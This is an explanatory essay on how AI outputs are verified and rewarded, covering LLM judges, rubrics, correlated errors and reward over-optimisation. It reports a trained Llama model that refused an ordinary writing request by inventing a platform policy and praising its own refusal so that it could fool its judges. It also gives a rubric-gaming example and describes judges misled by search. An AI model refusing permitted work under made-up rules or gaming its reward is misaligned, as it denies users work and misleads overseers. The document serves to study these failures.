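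Detecting errors is harder. Suppose another generator can write any whole number, and a detector has to decide whether any of those numbers break the rule. An adversary shows the detector −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on as examples that fit the rule. The detector must eventually conclude that the rule starts at −1 and that the generator makes errors, because otherwise it would be wrong if the rule did start there. The adversary then shows −2 and continues upwards until the detector concludes that the rule starts at −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the rule allows them all and the generator makes no errors, but the detector keeps returning to the verdict that it does.

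Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detecting errors in this setting is exactly as hard as identifying the rule, which is impossible for most collections of rules. But detection is possible for every list of rules if the detector is given labelled errors as well as correct examples. For instance, a detector given −6 as a labelled error can also reject −40.

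The theorem omits prompts, treats every statement as plainly true or false, and sets no limit on how many labels the detector may need. Real training text also contains corrections and court rulings that overturn earlier ones, so a language model does see some labelled errors. The comparison also favours the generator, which can keep to a narrow range of safe answers. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the extreme example of a model that never errs because it writes only "I am a language model". *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a range of tasks between generation and identification, graded by how many of the correct answers the learner has to cover. A model that writes varied memos on any merger is somewhere in that range.

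A more direct objection is that a good generator already contains a verifier, which needs no labels. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test the classifier on a mixture of half correct statements and half errors drawn uniformly at random, and prove that

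generator's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a well-calibrated model gets 10% of birthdays wrong, the classifier misjudges at most about 5% of the mixture, so judging is easier than generating in this sense.

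However, the guarantee is weakest when the generator usually fails, which is when search is most useful. If a generator fails 99% of the time, the same formula guarantees only that the classifier errs at most about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Few of the errors among a search's candidates are random, either. The model gives most of them a fairly high probability, so this classifier accepts them.

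Developers can also improve a verifier with fewer labels by labelling the answers it picks. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment with tiny arithmetic programs, 150 such labels improved a learned verifier more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. The advantage disappeared on real Python code, where 720 labels on the verifier's picks did slightly worse than 720 on random programs. Reddy and Karmakar suspect, but have not shown, that labelling the picks improved the verifier's scores for those programs but worsened its ranking of the others.

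### One success against every tempting error

A generator that writes 199 bad memos and one good one has done its part. The verifier still has to reject the 199.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples a learner needs to become that strict. The learner chooses from a finite set of checking rules, one of which is correct. If it only has to correctly judge most reasoning from one fixed source, the number of labelled examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. With a million rules, about 1,840 examples are enough to bring the error rate below 1% with 99% confidence.

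If the verifier must never accept faulty reasoning and sees only one correct solution to each training problem, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of rules. A million rules could require millions of examples. This is a worst case, and some families of rules need far fewer. Growth is also logarithmic again if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the verifier sees them all in training, but that condition fails for a merger question, which has countless acceptable memos.

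Balcan and colleagues also show that a program can use a strict enough verifier to generate solutions. Suppose a problem has one accepted solution of 20 steps, with 50 options at each step, and the verifier rejects any step that departs from it. A program can try the options one at a time and will find the solution in at most 1,000 checks. A verifier like this can be no easier to build than a generator. This method fails if there are too many options to try, or if the verifier checks only finished solutions.

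A verifier can avoid accepting wrong solutions by rejecting whatever it can't confirm, as it can with programs that might never halt. The strict learner in Balcan and colleagues' proof accepts a solution only if every rule that fits its examples would accept it. It never accepts faulty reasoning, but it may reject most correct solutions until it has seen very many examples. That caution does little harm with sorting functions, but a cautious verifier for memos might accept only those that closely follow an earlier ruling. This would work for routine mergers, but if no ruling covers a 30% stake with a budget veto, the verifier would reject all 200 memos.

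### Search finds what the verifier misses

A verifier can be accurate on average and still fail in a search. Balcan and colleagues describe a system that rewrites a rejected step of its reasoning until the verifier accepts it. The verifier's measured accuracy no longer applies, because the rewritten reasoning comes from a different source than the examples used to measure that accuracy.

This can happen even when no one writes a deceptive answer. Reddy and Karmakar's language-model judges scored Python programs without running them, and tests then measured the programs' real quality. The weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had also written the programs. Its picks were on average 83.5% as good as the best candidate when it chose between two, but 72.9% as good when it chose among 32.

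The judge scored the most overrated of the 32 programs 0.53 above its real quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. That program did not always have the highest score, so this figure overstates the harm to selection. But on 13% of the problems where quality varied, the judge gave at least 0.8 to a program whose real quality was 0.2 or less. Asking a model to write subtly faulty programs worked much less well. Most of them were correct, and the judge underrated them.

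Better judges may be much harder to mislead in this way. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the programs, its picks fell only from 85.5% to 82.1% of the best available, a difference that could be due to chance. But these problems were easy for Sonnet, and it judged the hardest of them as well as the easiest. Reddy and Karmakar suspect that a judge becomes unreliable when the task is at the limit of its ability, but their experiment could not test this. Their results support a narrower claim than their general warning about learned verifiers, because how much search misleads a verifier seems to depend on how hard the task is for it.

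With 200 candidate sorting functions, the check is unlikely to accept a faulty one, because a faulty function rarely passes 1,000 random lists. A bad memo is more likely to be accepted. A memo that never mentions the budget veto may read more clearly than one that tries to address it, and a verifier that rewards clarity will rank it higher. The more memos the generator writes, the more likely it is that one of them omits the veto and is still persuasive.

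### Criteria that people don't state or don't share

Everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, but senior lawyers can disagree about what makes a good memo. One may want a firm answer while another wants every doubt listed, and they may also disagree about whether a budget veto amounts to control. The criteria for judging a list or a memo would not help to judge a diagnosis.

Mathematics has unstated criteria too. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it accepts trivial theorems as well as valuable ones. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) points out that a generator therefore gets no examples of results that are correct but not worth having.

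One response is to write the criteria down, since a language model can read a new set of criteria without further training. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), using 5,003 judgements that people had also made, on material ranging from chemistry answers to chatbot conversations. They gave the same criteria to three inexpensive language models and two decision models. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

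On essays by people learning English, the three language models gave the same mark as the human raters 14% to 30% of the time, while an individual rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. In six of the seven collections with graded marks, every language model was harsher on average than the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. For instance, teachers might overlook small slips that a model penalises.

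On another dataset, which contained ratings of chatbot replies, a program that always gave the same marks would have matched people's ratings 60% of the time. None of the three language models did as well.

A model can learn these conventions. One of the decision models, Perplexity's Decider, matched the essay raters 51% of the time in one setting, about as often as the raters matched one another. But without labels from people who follow the conventions, it would be hard to know whether a verifier had learned the right ones, and most subjects have few such labels.

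Disagreement is harder to remove. For long answers to questions from Reddit, one rater matched the others only 55% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the combined ratings 68% of the time, and no judge did significantly better. A verifier could learn to predict the average rating, but that would not settle which of two lawyers is right about control.

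### Verdicts that take years

The sorting functions can be checked in seconds, but it may never become clear whether a memo's advice was right. If the memo advises the companies not to notify the authority, and the authority never examines the deal, nobody finds out.

Reddy and Karmakar propose a way around such delays, which they call proof-carrying cognition:

1. The model states its reasoning as claims with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the authority will treat the veto as control.
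2. A second model, trained only to predict real outcomes, scores each claim immediately.
3. As real outcomes arrive, they correct the second model, and the first model gains or loses under a rule that rewards honest probabilities.

One such rule penalises the squared error. For a claim made at 80% confidence, the penalty is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. If the real chance is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16, but claiming certainty would raise it to 0.20. The model minimises its average penalty by stating the probability it has grounds for.

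Developers could sometimes avoid the wait by training the models on documents from before a certain date and scoring the models' claims against what happened afterwards. For mergers, they could use years of past decisions as labels, though only for deals that an authority examined.

So far, the evidence comes almost entirely from computer programs, whose results are known immediately. A small model fitted to test results brought a judge's scores 59% closer to the programs' real quality. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate. A simpler correction that raised or lowered the scores without changing their order also reduced the average error, but such a correction cannot help best-of-N, because the same candidate still ranks first.

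Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge several difficulties. Nobody knows how to put a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a form that an experiment could settle automatically. A model might stick to safe, vague claims, or act on the world to make its own predictions come true. The second model is also a learned verifier, so it can make the same kinds of error as any other until the next real outcome arrives. The proposal would get more use out of each slow verdict, but someone would still have to run the experiment or wait for the ruling.

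### Verifiers that share the generator's mistakes

The simplest verifier for a language model is another copy of the same model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (a series of related models, such as Qwen3), and answers from other families. Results improved most when models checked answers from other families and least when they checked their own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

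A model seems more likely to accept another model's wrong answers if the two write similar solutions, as well as if they share an origin. Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were and found that these mistakes became more frequent as similarity increased, even between models from different families.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias on 8,707 exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

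Choosing a verifier from a different company could reduce the problem but may not remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Similar training can't explain all of this agreement, because some wrong options would mislead anyone.

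More recent models show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev, the other decision model, made with the most confidence. The language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96% of these cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Some of these errors may not be ordinary mistakes, because the human raters may have followed an unstated convention. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing Jev's least certain verdicts to a language model, accuracy rose at most 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight.

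Some studies give reason for caution about claims that judges favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a judge may seem to favour its own family when that family's answers are simply better. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, found no strong sign that leading models were more lenient towards models from their own family. But favouritism is a separate problem from shared error, because judges that all miss the same flaw will all be wrong without appearing to favour any family.

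In the merger example, suppose the companies' combined sales are €450 million, and the notification threshold was lowered last year from €500 million to a figure below €450 million. If most briefings online still give the old threshold, a generator and a verifier from different companies could both have learned it, and the verifier would approve a memo that says the companies need not notify. The program that checks whether a random list has been sorted correctly can't share the generator's errors in this way, because it isn't trained on the generator's text.

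### Is a language model already a general verifier?

A language model can read almost any criteria and judge almost anything another language model can write, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* improved results in several fields without extra training. One could argue from this that a general verifier already exists and developers only have to make it more accurate.

That is true of its range, but the definition also requires accuracy. In coding, the method recovered less than half of the available improvement, and coding has more text to learn from than most subjects.

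A model can count as a general generator even if it is often wrong, because the verifier can discard its bad outputs. A general verifier has to be more reliable, since no later step in the system discards its bad verdicts.

A better version of the objection is that the model can build a check for each task instead of relying on judgement alone. For the sorting functions, it could write the program that makes random lists and examines the outputs. For the memos, it could look up the current threshold, add up the sales and find earlier rulings on budget vetoes. If this cut a lawyer's time per memo from an hour to five minutes, checking all 200 would take about 17 hours instead of 200.

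This approach provides exact checks for many tasks that don't come with them, but tests that models write from an incomplete specification are often wrong. It works best when a task breaks down into facts the model can look up and rules a computer can run. With the merger, someone still has to decide whether the earlier rulings apply to this veto. A language model with tools can therefore come close to a general verifier on some tasks, but on others it only reduces the judgement needed.

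### What better models would change

A better generator makes the verifier's job easier on any fixed task. Suppose a new model writes 100 sound memos out of 200 instead of 10. The verifier that accepts 80% of sound memos and 20% of faulty ones would accept 80 sound and 20 faulty, so 80% of the accepted memos would be sound. That recovers 60% of the possible improvement, enough to meet the definition, although the verifier hasn't changed. But people will then give the generator harder questions, so errors will still far outnumber successes at the limit of what it can do.

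The shortage of labels should ease, because better models can probably learn a subject's standards from fewer examples and infer more of what people leave unstated. Stronger judges should also remain reliable when choosing among more candidates, provided they improve faster than the tasks get harder. Neither change would supply labels for questions that nobody has settled, or resolve disagreements between experts, such as two lawyers who disagree about control.

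As models improve, shared mistakes could make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar errors. Better models also make fewer errors overall, so a second model may be wrong less often than before. But it becomes less useful as a check on the first because it catches a smaller share of the first model's remaining errors.

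Of the obstacles to general verification, waiting for results depends least on the models. Better predictions could reduce the number of experiments and rulings needed, and automation could speed up some laboratory work. But a trial that measures a drug's effects over five years still takes five years, and until it ends a verifier can only predict the result.

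## Training models on tasks that have no exact check

RLVR rewards answers that pass an exact check, so it can't directly train a model to write better stories, summaries or merger memos. Developers use four main substitutes for the check:

| Substitute | Where the standard comes from | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | People's choices between pairs of answers | A model's estimate of how much people would like the answer |
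| Rubric | Written requirements for each task | A judge's view of which requirements the answer meets |
| Reference answer | A good answer to the same prompt | How much the answer has in common with the reference |
| Hidden known answer | A fact that the training program chooses and conceals | Whether other copies of the model can work out the fact |

The rest of the training usually works as it does in RLVR, making answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

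### Preference models

A preference model is a reward model that learns from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If the difference is three points, the chance is 95%.

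A reward model trained on people's choices between answers can score any number of new answers without further human work. But it learns whatever predicts those choices, which may include length or layout as well as quality. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this reliance on superficial features as one of the main weaknesses of reward models, along with the large number of comparisons they need.

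### Rubrics and how to game them

A rubric is a list of requirements for one task. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a model that writes small web applications. A language model reads the code of each application and assigns a reward:

- 0 if the output has the wrong format or the code contains errors
- 0.1 if the application would fail when it runs
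- 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) otherwise, where P adds up the penalties for missed requirements and stays just below 1

Any application that runs therefore scores higher than any that fails. Suppose the task is to write a tip calculator, with the invented requirements and penalties below. One application works but has no error message. The other shows a total of $23 whatever the bill is.

| Requirement | Penalty | Working application | Fixed-total application |
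|---|---|---|---|
| The page opens with boxes for the bill and the tip | 0.2 | met | met |
| Pressing Calculate shows a total | 0.4 | met | met |
| A negative bill produces an error message | 0.2 | missed | met |
| Pressing Reset empties the boxes | 0.2 | met | met |
| Reward | | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Training would favour the useless application. Changing the rubric's second requirement to "shows the bill plus the tip" would lower the reward for the fixed total to 0.68, but only if the judge notices the fault. The judge reads the code without running it, so a function named "add_tip" that always returns 23 might fool it. Preventing this requires a better judge as well as a better rubric.

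Jin and colleagues also used the judge's findings to direct the training. When an application scored below average, training penalised the tokens in the faulty code three times as strongly as the rest. After reinforcement learning, their model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of interactive web applications, was 41.25%, up 14.4 percentage points.

### Comparing answers with a reference

Jiang and colleagues reward answers for resembling a good answer to the same prompt. Before training, a language model picks out the reference's main points and the keywords for each, and writes short Python programs to check features of style such as length and formatting. During training, a program scores each main point as

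length of the longest run of keywords in the same order / number of keywords in whichever answer has more

The run can have gaps. If the keywords for "Why is the sky blue?" are "sunlight", "air molecules", "scatter" and "blue light", an answer that uses all of them except "air molecules", in that order, scores 3/4. The content score is the average over the main points, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

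No model has to judge the answers during training, so this reward adds less than 1% to the computation. However, a program that matches keywords can't check whether a sentence is true. For example, "Sunlight heats the air molecules until they scatter and turn into blue light" would get full marks for content.

The method did slightly better than the alternatives. Qwen2.5-3B trained with it averaged 31.1 on five open-ended tests, compared with 28.8 when a reward model provided the reward and 28.3 when GPT-4o-mini scored answers against a rubric. All three used 10,000 prompts. Training the model to imitate 100,000 reference answers gave 30.5, so much of the benefit may come from having good references. These are hardest to obtain for questions that no existing model or person answers well.

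### Hiding a known answer in the task

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, redesign the task so that it contains a fact the training program already knows. They call this reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). Their version, SpyRL, is based on a party game in which players try to identify a spy:

1. The program gives five copies of a model the same report to summarise, but blanks out 20% of the text for one copy, the spy.
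2. All five write a summary.
3. Each copy reads the summaries and votes for the one that it thinks the spy wrote.
4. The program compares the votes with its own record of who the spy was.

Voters earn 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise. Writers do better when they attract fewer votes. Let S be the number of votes for the spy and a the average number for the other four writers. With both of the method's adjustable weights set to 1, the spy's reward is −(S − a), and another writer who receives m votes gets

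(S − a)/4 − (m − a)

If the spy gets three votes and two other writers get one each, a is 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the two writers with one vote get 0.125 each, and the two with no votes get 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so one writer's reward can rise only if another's falls.

The check on the votes is exact, but the reward for a summary still depends on the voters' judgement. A comment in the published algorithm calls the writers' rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". SpyRL therefore uses an exact check to train a learned verifier, and it works only to the extent that looking uninformed correlates with being bad. A writer who has read the whole report can still produce a dull or badly organised summary without making anyone suspect a spy.

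In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave lower rankings to texts that had attracted more votes, across 100 games each of summarising and story writing. Ten PhD students also compared stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's stories to the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another.

SpyRL also beat training that used a rubric with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, winning 59% and 56% of comparisons on the two sets. When the rubric judge was GPT-4o, a much stronger model, SpyRL won 49% and 48%, so it performed about as well without the roughly $900 cost of GPT-4o's verdicts.

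### What happens when training pushes too hard

Training can exploit a verifier's mistakes, as best-of-N search can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, because enough human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a generator to score well with the smaller models.

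The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. If d measures how far training has moved the generator from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), the change in the large model's score roughly followed

d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It is back to where it started when d reaches 7.4, and further training makes the generator worse than it was at the beginning. Larger reward models, and ones with more training data, allowed a higher peak.

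### Ordinary and reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated this experiment with language-model judges, some of which reason before scoring. The "gold-standard judge", which stood in for people, was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It scored answers to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges.

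Ordinary judges learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well, and then practised with a reward for accurate scores:

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that gives a 7 when the gold judge gave a 5 therefore earns 0.95. Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train three small generators for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the generators' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

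Most generators trained with an ordinary judge reached the maximum score of 9 from that judge, but their scores from the gold judge eventually collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. When generators were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from the gold judge kept rising too. The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the gold judge before the generators were trained, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

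| Judge | Agreement | Did the generators keep scoring well with the gold judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate | 85.1 | No |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | Yes |

Judges' agreement on a fixed set of answers did not reliably predict the results of training with them. The ordinary judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but training with it still led to reward hacking. Training with a much smaller reasoning judge that had lower agreement did not, at least as measured by the gold judge.

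But the gold judge was wrong. Liu and colleagues read answers from one of the most successful generators, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Given a prompt for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, the generator refused, citing a platform policy, and added a line marking the end of the response. It then wrote a note praising the refusal and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. All of the about 100 answers they inspected used the same trick.

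The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to include a warning about the trick, but the judge still gave high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is a judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a fixed rival. On the benchmark's creative writing part, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

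The reasoning judges had apparently learned the gold judge's standards so well that they missed the same flaws it did. The other two generators did much worse on Arena-Hard-V2, so the outcome depends partly on which tricks a generator happens to find. Reading a sample of the answers was enough to expose this trick, which suggests that developers should keep people involved even when several strong judges agree.

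### Does training on mathematics help with conversation?

Developers could avoid unreliable rewards if training on tasks with exact checks also improved models on tasks without them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward* by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no previous training in conversation, on 5,000 prompts at a time. They varied only the type of prompt and the source of the reward.

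The table gives some of the results. MATH500 has exact answers, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare responses to open-ended requests with another model's responses. The main judge was Qwen2-72B, and the last column gives the scores from a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
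| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 | not tested |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 | not tested |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Training only on mathematics raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, although the training included no tasks of the kind that Arena-Hard tests. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 79.4, and improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Changing the reward made little difference on mathematics prompts, probably because answers to them don't vary much in the qualities that matter in conversation.

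More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard after training on 46 times as many questions, which covered many subjects and all had known answers. By contrast, the AlpacaEval score for chat training rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. The runs with more prompts also had more training steps, so the extra prompts may not account for the whole gain.

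The second judge ranked the models in the same order, but its Arena-Hard scores put chat training ahead of mathematics training by 7.7 points instead of 15.2. It did not score the untrained model, so only one judge measured the rise from 26.5 to 64.2.

Fooling the judges, as Liu and colleagues' Llama model did, seems unlikely to explain the chat-trained model's whole gain. Yin and colleagues trained for only 60 steps, whereas the Llama model's trick took hold after about 700. Chat training also improved scores on mathematics and coding tests, where a trick aimed at a judge would be useless. But nobody asked people to compare the answers.

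Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on mathematics made a model worse at writing. After Qwen3-4B played the spy game with mathematics problems, its stories won only 41% of comparisons with the original model's, and its summaries won between 42% and 46%. Training on stories improved summaries, and vice versa. The two studies used different training methods and different tests. Arena-Hard contains many technical questions, so training on mathematics may help a model answer those and still make it worse at writing stories.

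### Ord and Todd on the pace of progress

These experiments are relevant to a dispute about how much weak verification will limit AI progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects skills learned on checkable tasks to transfer less to other work, and performance on that work to level off at a lower point. Yin and colleagues' results partly support this view, because training with known answers levelled off well below training on chat. But the lower limit applied to one kind of reward, and training with an imperfect reward model exceeded it. It is still unclear how much more such a reward can improve performance before over-optimisation sets in.

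Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI's performance on hard-to-check tasks is only a couple of years behind, and expects AI to be superhuman at many of these tasks after four more years of current trends. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills carry over from tasks that are easier to check. Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

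The difficulty of checking is a matter of degree for some tasks more than for others. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating all hard-to-verify tasks as one kind. One commenter there expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. Money can pay for more lawyers' time or more laboratory experiments, but it can't settle disagreements between experts.

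A forecast by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, divides research taste into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will also work at full scale, which a laboratory can test. The other is judging whether the measured result reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the same rate, the model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption. The delay is only 20 months because faster progress elsewhere partly offsets the slower improvement.

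### How the hard-to-check tasks were graded

Todd's case rests mainly on rising benchmark scores, and each benchmark needed a way to grade answers. For conceptual reasoning, Todd cites LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from the non-profit Redwood Research. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark measures how close the models' scores are to the experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

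On research taste, Todd cites the benchmark described in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), in which a model designs experiments to improve an outcome, such as another model's performance on a specific task after further training, and a fixed coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best of the human experts' attempts. This is strong evidence of skill in choosing experiments. But because the benchmark supplies the goal and measures the result exactly, it tests only the part of research taste that can be checked and leaves out the choice of what to study.

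The legal evidence comes from Harvey LAB, a set of realistic tasks from the legal software company Harvey. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Someone has to decide beforehand what a complete answer to each task contains, so the set only covers tasks where people could agree on that. All-or-nothing scores can also make progress look sudden. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on one research task, and found steady partial progress that a pass-or-fail grade would have hidden.

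*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects and had people compare the results with what a paid professional had delivered. The best agent's work was at least as good on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 about a year later. These results are the best support for Todd's view, since few of the projects have an exact check. They are weaker evidence about work whose quality takes years to appear, because a client can usually tell whether a design or an animation meets the brief by looking at it.

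METR got less encouraging results from new tests of judgement, which it published in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Todd could accept both results, since they show how good models are now, not how fast they are improving.

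Benchmarks also tend to favour tasks that are easy to check, as Wei noted. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* describes a benchmark on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, while AI's economic effects remained muted.

Rising scores on these benchmarks show that models can improve at many kinds of work without a general verifier, either through transfer or because developers build a separate reward for each kind. They are not evidence that a general verifier exists, because each benchmark had its own way of grading.

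A grading method can also be good enough to measure progress but too slow to use in training. People can compare a few hundred freelance projects by hand, but each long training run in Liu and colleagues' study needed scores for more than a million answers. Developers who want to train on such work have to train a verifier on a limited number of human verdicts, and the generator can then exploit the verifier's mistakes.

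LMCA comes closest to testing for a general verifier, because the models themselves do the judging. If the models match the experts by 2028, they will be able to score arguments in a field with no exact check about as well as people can. They might still fail as a training reward. The ordinary judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment also agreed closely with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers, but they stopped doing so once a generator started training against them.
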